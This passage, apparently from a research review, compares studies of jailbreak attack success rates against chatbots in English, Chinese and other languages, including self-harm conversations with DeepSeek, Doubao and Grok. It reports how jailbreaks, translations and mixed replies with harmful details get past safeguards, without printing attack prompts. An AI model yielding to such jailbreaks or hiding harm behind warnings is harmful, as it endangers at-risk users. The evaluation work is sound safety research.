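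Most of the gap came from Doubao, which did 87.5 percentage points worse in ordinary conversation than in the combined format, a difference of seven conversations out of eight. It therefore gave suitable help in time in at most one of the eight ordinary conversations. Gemini did 37.5 points worse, while ChatGPT did 12.5 points better, a difference of one conversation. With only eight conversations per chatbot, these comparisons are exploratory, but the result for Doubao is too large to dismiss easily.

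It would be unfair to call Doubao generally unsafe. Liu and colleagues tested it only in English, and they excluded any crisis notice that the app displayed separately from the model's reply. Colville also tested a later point in a conversation, when his questions had turned openly to self-harm, and Doubao did well. Together, the two results suggest that it may handle an explicit disclosure much better than a gradual one. They also make Colville's general claim harder to defend, since a chatbot that refuses a jailbreak in a short test can still miss a user who never states the danger plainly.

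Liu and colleagues also measured how much results vary when the language, wording and app stay the same. They repeated two of the conversations with every chatbot in every format, giving 18 pairs. In four pairs, the chatbot either first recommended suitable help at a different message in each attempt or recommended it in only one of them.

### How few studies attempt a jailbreak

Jailbreak tests are a small part of the research on chatbots and suicide. Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) searched six databases for studies from January 2020 to December 2025 for their systematic review, *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, which has not yet been peer-reviewed. They kept 29 of 1,042 candidate papers. Twenty examined only how chatbots respond when a user discloses a risk, two developed chatbots or ways of evaluating them, and one was a jailbreaking study. The other six combined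 approaches, so some may also have included jailbreaks.

Kelly and colleagues found few overtly harmful replies under ordinary conditions, but reported that jailbreak attempts "easily led to problematic responses". Because so few studies support that conclusion, it applies better to the tactics and models tested than to chatbots in general. The review also found that proprietary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude gave better replies about suicide than open-source ones, in which it included DeepSeek. Its search ended before Stamatis and colleagues published their 100-run repeat, which found far fewer failures on scripts that had bypassed several chatbots' safeguards months earlier.

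## Controlled comparisons of English and Chinese

Colville's attempts were too few to measure a language gap, and the scripted tests were only in English. In the first half of 2025, two teams put many questions to DeepSeek's models in both languages and got opposite results. One team found DeepSeek much less safe in English, as Colville did six months later, while the other found it less safe in Chinese.

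### Most of a 21.7-point gap comes from one model

In March 2025, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, reported on two DeepSeek models. V3 is an ordinary chat model, while R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The team wrote 3,100 test cases around the categories of a Chinese government standard for generative AI and prepared them in both languages. Two model judges, GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, graded the replies, and people checked a sample. These are the attack success rates for direct requests, in per cent:

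| Category | V3, Chinese | V3, English | R1, Chinese | R1, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of core socialist values | 4.5 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 59.5 |
| Discrimination | 14.1 | 21.1 | 27.3 | 54.3 |
| Commercial misconduct | 12.4 | 11.2 | 28.0 | 69.0 |
| Infringement of rights | 6.1 | 9.4 | 19.7 | 66.1 |
| Average of the four | 9.3 | 12.9 | 22.5 | 62.2 |

Ying and colleagues report an average language gap of 21.7 points, with English weaker. The table gives the same figure, but it averages two very different gaps. Before rounding, V3's is 3.6 points and R1's is 39.8, and

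(3.6 + 39.8) / 2 = 21.7.

R1 therefore supplies about 92% of the gap. Someone who used V3 in both languages would hardly have noticed a difference.

The paper's text states that English was weaker in every category for both models, but its table shows V3 giving slightly more unsafe replies in Chinese on commercial misconduct. If the team divided its cases evenly among the standard's 31 subcategories, that category had 500 cases, with 62 unsafe replies in Chinese and 56 in English, a difference that could easily be chance. V3's overall gap, over some 2,900 scored cases, is too large to be chance, but a model judge that is a little stricter in English could produce it.

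R1's gap is much harder to dismiss. Ying and colleagues suggest that R1 is weaker because its visible reasoning creates extra risk, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. R1 shows its reasoning in both languages, yet its attack success rate is 13 points above V3's in Chinese and 49 points above it in English. Visible reasoning could explain that pattern only if it were far more dangerous in English, and the team gives no reason why it would be.

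The team then reworked 1,000 of its questions with known jailbreak tactics, and this time people reviewed all of the two models' replies. Attacks on V3 succeeded 95% to 100% of the time in most categories, and 100% of the time in both languages in two of them. Attacks on R1 typically succeeded 80% to 90% of the time in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English, so R1's gap between the two languages shrank from about 40 points to about five.

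Some of this narrowing is unavoidable, because a rate of 90% in one language leaves little room for the other to be worse. But the jailbreaks still reduced the difference between the languages when measured by odds, which avoid that problem. For direct requests, R1 gave about 0.29 unsafe replies for every safe one in Chinese and 1.65 in English, nearly six times as many. For jailbreaks, taking the middle of each range, the figures are about 5.7 and 9, only 1.6 times as many.

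This makes the paper weaker support for Colville than its headline figure suggests. In his test, the English and Chinese results differed only with the jailbreak. With R1, the gap was large for direct requests and mostly disappeared with jailbreaks.

### The opposite result

Two months later, *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that safeguards were weaker in Chinese than in English. The team, mostly at the University of Sydney, wrote or adapted 32 harmful questions in English and translated them into Chinese. They tested the questions on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-R1 through the models' APIs.

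Each question took six forms: a direct request, a combination of four jailbreak tactics, and four variants that each left out or changed part of that combination. Repeating each test 25 times produced 38,400 replies in total. Two bilingual researchers labelled each reply, and a third settled their disagreements. An attack counted as successful only if the reply contained concrete unsafe content.

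| Model | Direct request, Chinese | Direct request, English | Combined jailbreak, Chinese | Combined jailbreak, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0% | 38.5% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.3% | 10.8% | 84.8% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.3% | 4.7% | 76.6% | 79.1% |
| Qwen-Max | 1.3% | 0% | 89.3% | 79.7% |

R1 was weaker in Chinese in all six forms, with a language gap of −4.5 points for direct requests and −15.6 for the combined jailbreak. Across the four models and six forms, Chinese had the higher rate in 21 of 24 comparisons. Huang and colleagues write that every model was consistently weaker in Chinese, which slightly overstates the result because Gemini was weaker in English in two forms.

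The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It prints a success rate for every question, and for the combined jailbreak in Chinese, these average to exactly the rates in its summary. In English, R1's 32 rates average 54.6%, but the summary gives 69.1%, and Gemini's average 55.0%, but the summary gives 79.1%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Using the question-by-question rates, R1's gap would be about −30 points instead of −15.6, and Gemini would be 22 points weaker in Chinese instead of slightly weaker in English. R1's English rates for direct requests also average 5.0%, not the 10.8% in the summary. Both sets of figures show R1 is weaker in Chinese, but they differ by a factor of about two on the size of the gap.

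Asking each question 25 times gives a good estimate of how often it succeeds but adds no new questions, so the comparison between languages rests on 32 pairs. Under the combined jailbreak, R1 failed more often in Chinese on 23 pairs and more often in English on five, with four ties. If language made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in a thousand. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for this result, though not for Colville's.

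Results still varied widely between questions. One question succeeded against R1 in 96% of attempts in Chinese and 12% in English, while another succeeded in 16% in Chinese and 68% in English. Testing only one question on each model could therefore have led to almost any conclusion about language. The language gap also depended on topic, with attacks on GPT-4o succeeding more often in English for illegal activities (37.1%, against 21.6% in Chinese) but far more often in Chinese for privacy (73.3%, against 1.3% in English), although only three questions dealt with privacy.

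The tactic could also matter more than the language. When the team removed one of the four tactics, R1's rate fell by about 45 points in both Chinese and English.

Huang and colleagues suggest that safeguards were weaker in Chinese because Chinese internet users have developed many euphemisms, homophones and veiled expressions to get past censors, and safety training may not cover them all. This may well be a weakness of Chinese safeguards, but it is an odd explanation for their result, because their Chinese questions were translated from English and checked for closeness of meaning, so they presumably contained few native euphemisms.

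### Where the two studies disagree

R1 is the one model for which both teams report a rate in each language.

| R1's attack success rate | Chinese | English | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, Ying and colleagues | 22.5% | 62.2% | +39.8 |
| Direct requests, Huang and colleagues | 15.3% | 10.8% | −4.5 |
| Jailbreaks, Ying and colleagues | 80–90% | 85–95% | about +5 |
| Jailbreaks, Huang and colleagues | 84.8% | 69.1% | −15.6 |

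In Chinese, both teams found that R1 failed on roughly a fifth of direct requests and more than four fifths of jailbreaks. Almost all of the disagreement is in the English results, so an explanation needs to account for why R1 did so much worse in one team's English tests than in the other's.

The difference between direct requests and jailbreaks cannot explain this, because both teams tested both, and within each study R1 was weaker in the same language each time. The type of request does affect how safe a model looks overall. On direct requests in Chinese, Qwen-Max was among the safest models in both studies, with average failure rates of 3.6% and 1.3%, but it failed 89.3% of the time when Huang and colleagues used their combined jailbreak.

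Model versions probably explain little either. Both teams were probably using the same R1, since they had presumably finished testing before its next release, which is labelled 0528, apparently for 28 May 2025. But results can vary a great deal between versions. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives a jailbreak score of 66.7% for the version of DeepSeek's V3 labelled 0324 and 34.4% for the later V3.1. This is a reason for caution in applying either study to Colville's test in September, when DeepSeek may have been running a newer model.

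Grading is a more serious possibility, at least for direct requests. Ying and colleagues mainly used model judges to grade replies to these requests, while Huang and colleagues used people. Later work suggests this choice can matter. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several automatic graders with human labels on 236 replies. A model judge with a general safety instruction matched the human labels 87% of the time, while one with a separate marking guide for every question reached 95%. The paper also cites earlier research in which changing the grader moved attack success rates by nearly 30 points.

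Even so, bad grading would have to be very bad to create R1's gap by itself. Suppose that R1 was really no worse in English than in Chinese, with 22.5% of its replies unsafe, and that the judges caught every unsafe reply. To report 62.2%, they would have had to wrongly flag a share *f* of the safe ones, where

0.225 + 0.775*f* = 0.622,

which makes *f* about 51%. Yet the same judges flagged only 12.9% of V3's English replies, including the ones that really were unsafe. For errors to explain the gap, something about R1's English replies in particular must have misled them. Its visible reasoning might have done so, since a model can discuss a harmful request at length before declining it, but Ying and colleagues do not say whether the judges read it. Nor can model judges explain the results for jailbreaks, where people reviewed R1's replies in both studies and still found opposite gaps.

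That leaves the questions themselves, which seem to me the likeliest source of the disagreement.

Ying and colleagues designed their questions for China, around a Chinese standard. Huang and colleagues organized their 32 questions around Google's safety policy and adapted 20 of them from JailbreakBench and HarmBench, two public English collections. Each team found R1 safer in the language its questions were made for. One would expect this if DeepSeek's Chinese safety training resembles the Chinese standard and its English safety training resembles the well-known English tests. Translated questions would then differ in part from those the model had learned to refuse.

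Some independent evidence supports this. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models treat requests that would shift power between people, cites work by Pan and Xu in which Chinese models refused questions about Chinese politics more often in Chinese than in English. Its own requests don't concern Chinese politics, and in one comparison, 22 models refused them about as often in Chinese as they did on average across eight languages. But politics can't fully explain R1's gap, which was 41 points on commercial misconduct and 46 on infringement of rights, about the same as the 45 points on core socialist values.

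Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A team could do so by writing half of its questions in each language, translating every question into the other, and having the same people grade all the replies. If the explanation is right, R1 should be weaker on the translations than on the originals, whichever language the questions were written in.

The explanation also fits Colville's result poorly. His tactic came from the Raine lawsuit, so he presumably translated it from English into Chinese. If models are safer in the language a request was originally written in, DeepSeek should have done better in English, but it did worse. Either a question's original language matters less for self-harm than for other subjects, or something else made the app safer in Chinese, or the result was due to chance.

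Colville's outcome for DeepSeek would not take much luck. Suppose that Colville's tactic worked on DeepSeek as often as these jailbreaks worked on R1. With the middle of the ranges that Ying and colleagues report, the probability that one attempt in each language would succeed in English and be refused in Chinese is 0.90 × 0.15, or about 14%. With the rates from Huang and colleagues, it is 0.69 × 0.15, or about 10%. The outcome is therefore almost as likely if Chinese is the weaker language as if English is, and it gives very little reason to prefer one study to the other.

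### How much of this concerns self-harm

Very little of this evidence concerns self-harm. The closest subcategory that Ying and colleagues scored is "health endangerment", one of seven under infringement of rights, and their tables give no separate figure for it. Psychological counselling falls under a fifth category, services with special safety requirements, which they left unscored in both languages because grading it takes expert knowledge that neither model judges nor ordinary reviewers have. Self-harm is a separate category only in the paper's test of DeepSeek's image generator.

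Huang and colleagues' harmful-content category has eight questions and lists eight kinds of content, including content that promotes or encourages self-harm. If each kind has one question, only one question, repeated many times, covers self-harm. That question would also be about content that encourages self-harm, not a person at risk asking for information. Across the whole category, not just self-harm, R1's result is strongly in the opposite direction to Colville's, with the combined jailbreak succeeding 91.5% of the time in Chinese and 44.0% in English.

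A language gap measured across dozens of unrelated subjects is only a rough guide to the gap for self-harm, which may not follow the same pattern. Developers can train a model to recognize distress and offer help, but that training has no equivalent for questions about trade secrets. In English tests by Stamatis and colleagues, one model did well on some self-harm questions and badly on others.

### Whether DeepSeek is safe in Chinese

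Colville's result could mean that DeepSeek's safeguards are sound in Chinese but fail to carry over into English. Tests in Chinese alone can help check this. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), who work at the state-owned telecommunications company China Unicom, used one such test in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. The test, CHiSafetyBench, follows the same government standard.

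Part of the test gives a model risky questions and measures how often it refuses and how often it produces something harmful. R1 refused 67.6% of the questions and had a harm rate of 0%, while V3 refused 59.8% and had a harm rate of 0.43%. About a third of R1's replies and two fifths of V3's were therefore neither refusals nor counted as harmful, so the low harm rates are weaker support for the idea that Chinese is safe than they first appear.

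Some of those replies would ordinarily count as harmful. In one of the bad replies that Zhang and colleagues print as examples, both models suggest ways to practise age discrimination. R1 nevertheless has a harm rate of zero, so the threshold for harm must be high. R1 refused 94.0% of questions on violations of values but only 32.0% of those on discrimination. The refusal test covers only these two subjects, so the harm rates don't measure how the models answer questions on health.

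R1's measured failure rate in Chinese therefore depends on the test and on what counts as a failure. On CHiSafetyBench, it is 0% if only replies marked as harmful count, and 32.4% if everything short of a refusal counts. Ying and colleagues found a rate of 22.5% using different questions based on the same standard. The ranking of R1 and V3 also varies, because R1 did better than V3 on refusals but worse on the questions from Ying and colleagues.

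Another part of CHiSafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model can recognize risky content. V3 answered 84.2% correctly and R1 71.4%, while the best of the other models reached 91.1%. These scores don't show whether a model would act on the risks it recognizes, but they give no sign that DeepSeek was unusually safe in Chinese.

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, the same group (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, a process called distillation. Their harm rates in Chinese ranged from 0.86% to 7.13%, and four of the six were worse at recognizing risky content than the models they had started from. The researchers then trained the whole R1 family on about 50,000 further examples, some about safety and some about reasoning, and the refusal rate rose by about 18 points.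 These smaller models matter mainly to people who run DeepSeek on their own computers, and users of the public app may never encounter them.

Doubao apparently never failed in Colville's test, but the underlying model also did less well when other people tested it. Ying and colleagues gave five other Chinese models the same questions, apparently in Chinese, since they compare the results with R1's Chinese average. Doubao's rates average 18.9%, about twice V3's 9.3%. They tested a January 2025 version of the model, and few if any of the questions were about self-harm, so the result doesn't contradict Colville's. But it makes his one clean result for Doubao weaker evidence of generally strong safeguards in Chinese.

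The mixed reply that Colville saw in English also occurs in Chinese. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that models tested in Mandarin gave warnings but sometimes supplied partial or suggestive harmful instructions.

### Models from 2026

Newer models are still vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a report from the research organization FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request but failed 98% to 100% of the time under jailbreaks. The tests covered subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, but not self-harm.

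The most useful recent evidence on language comes from Li and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent and Beijing Normal University. They tested 11 models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, on 3,489 prompts, about half in English and half in Chinese. On the main set of prompts, which mixes direct requests with familiar jailbreaks, the models' rates of unsafe replies ranged from 2% to 33%. On a harder set, which hides the harmful request inside a complicated task, eight of the 11 models exceeded 40%.

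The models were generally less safe in Chinese than in English, and less safe over several messages than in response to a single one. This agrees with Huang and colleagues but is a little surprising, because most of the models come from Chinese companies. Li and colleagues ran every model on their own machines with no filters or system prompt, so the weaker safety in Chinese came from the models or the test. An app built on a model with weak Chinese refusals could still be safer in Chinese if the company added good Chinese filters.

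The test may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues had another DeepSeek model, V3.2, write the prompts in both languages, and they do not describe the Chinese prompts as translations of the English ones. The Chinese prompts may therefore be harder. Their marking guides should have made the grading more consistent, but consistent grading can't correct for a difference in difficulty between the two sets of prompts. The comparison also combines 84 kinds of harm, so it cannot show which language is safer for a question about self-harm.

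The direction of the gap probably also depends on the developer. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) compared ten languages and found that English was the safest for the open-source models but among the least safe for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

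## Tests across many languages

If a chatbot refuses more reliably in Chinese than in English, testing only those two languages cannot show whether its Chinese safeguards are unusually strong or its English ones unusually weak. Asking the same questions in Arabic, Korean or Swahili helps distinguish these possibilities, because a model that refuses less reliably in English than in every other language tested probably has a problem with English. English was clearly the safest language in such tests in 2023, but the results have changed since then.

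### The early finding

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) opens with a question about self-harm. ChatGPT refused to answer it in English and Chinese but tended to give unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili.

They began with 15 harmful questions, which they machine-translated into 30 languages and sorted by how much web text exists in each language. ChatGPT's attack success rate rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. They then assembled MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful questions in English, and had native speakers translate it into nine other languages. These are the attack success rates when they sent the questions as direct requests:

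| Language | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| Chinese | 2.22% | 3.49% |
| High-resource average (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.34% | 3.60% |
| Medium-resource average (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.32% | 4.13% |
| Low-resource average (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.92% | 10.16% |

Both models did slightly worse in Chinese than in English. GPT-4 failed on three of the 315 questions in English, 11 in Chinese and 40 in Bengali. Its language gap for Chinese was −2.5 points.

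Deng and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training, which developers do mostly in English even though a model learns many languages from its initial training text. To test a remedy, they had a model generate safety examples in several languages and trained ChatGPT further on them. Its average rate of unsafe answers fell by about 6 points for direct requests and 21 points for jailbreaks, which supports their explanation, though the model also became somewhat less useful.

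The team also added a well-known jailbreak to every question. GPT-4's rate of unsafe replies rose to 28.3% in English and averaged 40.7% in the other nine languages. The gap between English and the other languages was larger in percentage points than for direct requests, but much smaller in odds. The odds of an unsafe reply were less than twice as high outside English with the jailbreak, compared with nearly seven times as high for direct requests. Jailbreaks had a similar effect on DeepSeek-R1 in the tests by Ying and colleagues. However, Deng and colleagues translated only the questions and left the jailbreak in English, so every prompt contained some English. Colville's test was different because he tried the tactic itself in both English and Chinese.

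Failures also tended to fall on the same questions across languages. ChatGPT gave an unsafe reply to 44.8% of the questions in at least one of the nine languages. If its failures in different languages had been independent, with the same average rate in each language, the figure would have been about 62%.

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues likewise found more unsafe replies in lower-resource languages, but also more irrelevant ones. A model that misunderstands a harmful question cannot give a useful harmful answer, so its safeguards can look stronger than they are.

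### When English became the weakest language

In May 2026, a team at Stanford University released a much larger test in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which it revised in August. The team sent the MultiJail questions to 61 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. It asked each question ten times in each of ten languages, which produced about 1.9 million replies. (This is not the Zhang of the China Unicom studies.)

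In 22 of the 61 configurations, the attack success rate was highest in English.

| Model family | Overall attack success rate | Configurations weakest in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |

The older pattern persists in GPT models, which often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, both low-resource languages. Grok, xAI's model, showed the reverse most strongly, with rates of 35.2% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. These figures presumably describe its weaker versions, since no Grok configuration exceeded 28.1% overall.

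The count of 22 overstates how broad the result is. A configuration is one model at one level of randomness, and the team ran most models at four levels. English was weakest for six of the 16 models. Randomness had little effect on a model's safety in each language, so four configurations of one model are close to a single piece of evidence.

Six of 16 is still more than chance would normally produce. If all ten languages were equally safe, English would be the weakest for any given model one time in ten, and it would be the weakest for six or more of 16 models about once in 300 tests. But that calculation treats the models as independent, and four of the six are versions of Grok, which xAI probably trained in similar ways. The safest reading is that the reversal is real for Grok, and that showing it in other model families would take separate evidence.

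### Separating the language from the question

An attack success rate combines several causes. A model may be unsafe in general, it may be unsafe in one language, or the test may contain a question that is unusually hard to refuse in that language. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford separated these causes with a method from educational testing, where examiners need to distinguish a weak student from a hard exam question. Their formula for the probability of a safe reply is

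P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

| Symbol | What it measures | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general | Model |
| δ | How much safer the model is in this language than its English baseline; negative if less safe | Model and language |
| β | How hard the question is to refuse in English | Question |
| γ | How much harder the language makes refusal for all models | Language |
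| τ | Any further difficulty of this question in this language | Question and language |
| α | How sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones | Question |

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. The terms in the first bracket make a safe reply more likely, and those in the second make it less likely. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero, so English is the baseline for every other language.

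An invented example shows how the terms combine. Take a model with θ = 0.9, close to the average in the study, and a question that is fairly easy to refuse, with α = 1 and β = −2. In English, the probability of a safe reply is

σ(0.9 + 2) = σ(2.9) ≈ 95%.

Now suppose that the model is slightly safer in another language, with δ = 0.3, and that γ and τ are zero there. The probability becomes

σ(0.9 + 0.3 + 2) = σ(3.2) ≈ 96%.

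If this one question also has τ = 2 in that language, perhaps because the translation sounds more innocent, the probability falls to

σ(3.2 − 2) = σ(1.2) ≈ 77%.

The model is safer in the second language on ordinary questions but much less safe on this one. A tester who asked only this question would wrongly conclude that the model was generally less safe in that language. Colville's test carried the same risk because his result depended on a single tactic.

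The hardest step is telling γ from τ. If models fail more often in Swahili, the formula could account for this with one effect for the whole language (γ) or with separate effects for hundreds of questions (τ). To separate them, the team assumed that most values of τ are close to zero. It also chose the 40 questions that behaved most alike in all ten languages and used them as fixed points for the scale. When the team replaced English with another language as the standard, two lists of the 100 largest values of τ typically shared only about 55 entries. That is far more than chance would give, but it shows that the list depends partly on the method.

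### How much the language predicts

The team also hid a fifth of its results and tried to predict them from the rest. It measured how well each method ranked safe replies above unsafe ones, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning a perfect ranking.

| Information used for the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Language only | 0.53 |
| Model only | 0.70 |
| Model and language | 0.71 |
| Question and language | 0.89 |
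| Full formula | 0.94 |

Knowing only the language of a prompt was almost useless. Knowing both the model and the language raised the score by only 0.01 over knowing the model alone, even though the combination accounts for models such as Grok that are weaker in English. The particular question mattered far more, as Huang and colleagues had also found in English and Chinese.

One reply to each question was also a poor measure. The main factor behind the models' safety accounted for only 24% of the variation in the results when the team used one reply per question, but 73% when it used ten, because the random differences had largely averaged out. Models were most predictable in English and least predictable in low-resource languages, where there were more questions that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

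### How small DeepSeek's reversal is

The four DeepSeek configurations are one chat model at four levels of randomness. Its attack success rate was about 3%, or an average of about nine of the 315 questions in each language. The model was weaker in English than in any of the other nine languages, including Chinese. This agrees with the direction of Colville's result and with the small gap Ying and colleagues found for DeepSeek's V3.

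The size of the gap is harder to establish because the tables in the Stanford paper give DeepSeek's rate across all ten languages, with no separate rate for Chinese. With so few failures, the gap is probably small in absolute terms. One percentage point would be about three questions. This is also the result for only one model, and English had a one-in-ten chance of coming last by chance alone, which is not negligible.

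The team also measured this gap on direct requests, sending the MultiJail questions without a jailbreak. Colville's chatbots refused in both languages until he used the tactic. A model could be slightly weaker in English on direct requests and still respond to a jailbreak the same way in both languages, or show the opposite gap.

Ying and colleagues and Huang and colleagues disagreed about R1, and one explanation was that DeepSeek's models are safest in the language in which the questions were first written. The result counts against this explanation, because MultiJail was first written in English and DeepSeek's chat model did worst in English. Either the explanation is wrong, or it applies to R1 but not to the chat model.

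Self-harm questions are only part of MultiJail. Across all 61 configurations and ten languages, the models replied safely to them 94.6% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harassment and 97.8% for requests for personal information. The self-harm figure combines English with Chinese and DeepSeek with the other models. Self-harm questions were not a common source of extreme differences between languages. Of the 100 combinations of question and language with the largest τ, the team tagged three as self-harm, 18 as theft and 23 as violence.

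The team argues that safety is largely one general trait, because models that refused one kind of harmful request usually refused the others. If so, a gap measured on all subjects would be a reasonable guide to the gap for self-harm. The evidence was weaker on a second set of questions, where the main factor was 3.3 times as strong as the next, compared with 7.4 times on MultiJail. Even if safety is a general trait, there can be exceptions, such as GPT-5.2's uneven results on self-harm prompts in English.

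### Errors that could imitate a language gap

Grok was the only model family that showed signs of poor comprehension, so the team checked whether this explained its result. A model judge found that Grok had misunderstood the prompt in 2.2% of its replies, and correcting for these changed the attack success rate by less than one point. The rate in English was still 6 to 9 points higher than in every low-resource language.

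The check did not cover DeepSeek, whose overall rate is so low that a correction of even half a point would matter. This gap makes DeepSeek's results in Swahili or Javanese less certain, but it matters much less for Chinese, which a model from a Chinese company can be expected to understand.

Translation errors were more common than one would expect in a set that native speakers had translated. The Stanford team asked native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to rate 945 translations. The raters judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable faults in another 66, so about 11% had some problem. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up, and in Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink had become one about secretly drinking it.

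Errors like these tend to make the question sound more innocent, so a model is more likely to answer it. On average, τ was 0.58 for the bad translations and 0.13 for the good ones. Mistranslation therefore made models look less safe in the other languages than they were. Correcting the translations would probably make English look worse by comparison, so mistranslation is a poor explanation for the reversal.

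Translation quality had little to do with most differences between languages. Its correlation with τ was about −0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. The automated quality scores hardly matched native speakers' ratings in Chinese, which could have hidden a stronger relationship. But the native speakers' own ratings were even less related to τ, with a correlation of −0.01.

Even an accurate translation can change how dangerous a question seems. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated questions that had unusually large values of τ. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or to American racial categories. In five of those 12, they thought the translation had also made the question less threatening or less specific, or changed its formality. Thirty examples are too few to show how common this is, but such a shift could determine whether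 a jailbreak works if it depends on a plausible reason for asking.

Grading errors are the greatest concern for the DeepSeek results. The team used GPT-5.2 as the judge and counted a refusal as unsafe if it still included some useful harmful details. Two people checked 300 replies and agreed with the judge on 93% and 97% of them. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement averaged 0.96 in English and 0.73 in Chinese, although each figure is based on only 30 replies.

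DeepSeek's overall rate also depended on the judge. At the standard level of randomness, it was 2.8% with GPT-5.2, 2.0% with Google's Gemini and 3.6% with Anthropic's Claude. In an average language, that means about six questions with Gemini and eleven with Claude. With a difference of five questions between judges, these results cannot firmly establish a gap that may be smaller. Grok's reversal is much too large for the choice of judge to explain.

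GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 questions as benign or mostly harmless, including one about preventing criminals from using a stolen credit card number. A model that answers such a question has not necessarily failed. Each language had only about nine failures, so a few questionable ones could change which language ranks last.

### A second set of questions

The team repeated the test on XSafety, another multilingual collection, whose makers used Google Translate. XSafety shares only four of its ten languages with the first test. The team collected one reply per question, and English was the weakest language in 22 of 53 configurations.

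The matching total of 22 is partly a coincidence. Eight of the 22 configurations in the replication were GPT models, none of which had been weakest in English on MultiJail, so at most 14 of the original 22 can have shown the pattern again. The rest either no longer showed it or were not among the 53. The replication confirms that some models are weakest in English, but it is less convincing about which ones.

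One objection is that the MultiJail questions may work better in English than in translation because people wrote them in English. The Stanford team replies that every model received the same translations, so awkward wording cannot explain why Grok did worst in English and Gemini did not. This is a good argument about the differences between model families, but some models may still be more sensitive than others to natural-sounding wording.

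The team has no firm explanation for the reversal but speculates that safety filters may respond more readily to text in low-resource languages, or that developers balance helpfulness and safety differently. Neither idea directly explains why a Chinese company's model would refuse more reliably in Chinese, which is not a low-resource language.

### A joint test by government institutes

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a test by AI safety institutes and other government bodies in which people did the final grading. Singapore led the exercise, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. This is the exercise that found mixed replies in Mandarin. It covered two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages including Mandarin and Cantonese.

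The English set contained 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, but had no self-harm category. The jailbreaks also differed from Colville's, since many tried to make a model reveal a password or ignore earlier instructions.

Vij and colleagues report an acceptability rate, the share of replies that people considered both safe and relevant. It averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, but they do not identify which model got which score. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with every language within about 10 to 15 percentage points. The models did worst on jailbreaks, especially outside English. On privacy, however, English scored lower than several other languages, trailing the best by about 8 points on one model and 14 on the other.

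Both models did better in English than in Mandarin. In Cantonese, unacceptable replies were about as common as in English, and when the two languages disagreed, neither was consistently safer. But the Cantonese set had only 148 prompts, on privacy and intellectual property. It left out jailbreaks, the hardest category, which could easily explain its better result.

Translation affected this exercise too. In one Malay prompt, a request to forge someone's handwriting became a request to copy it, which sounds much less suspicious. Machine translation into Cantonese often produced Mandarin words and simplified characters, which a native speaker had to correct. The institutes concluded that literal translation was not enough and that testers should adapt prompts to each language and culture. Adapted prompts would sound more natural, but it would be harder to claim that testers had asked the same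 question in two languages.

The finding about mixed replies is the most useful one for Colville's result. These replies also appeared in Cantonese, in several other languages and, on privacy questions, in English. The model judge often accepted them because they included a warning, while the human graders rejected them. This was the most common reason for disagreement between the judge and the graders.

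The judge and the human graders disagreed on 10.6% of the Mandarin replies and at most 5% of the English ones. If a judge overlooks mixed replies more often in Chinese, its results will make Chinese look safer than it is. This error could make English appear several points weaker than Chinese, which is enough to matter for a model like DeepSeek's. It cannot explain Colville's result, because he read the replies himself and noticed the harmful details despite the warnings.

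Most of the exercise's results came from one run per language, and often a single person graded them. Its finding that English was usually safer is therefore only indicative, though it agrees with the older pattern. Neither model tested came from Grok's or DeepSeek's developer, so the finding does not contradict the Stanford result.

### Self-harm questions in three languages

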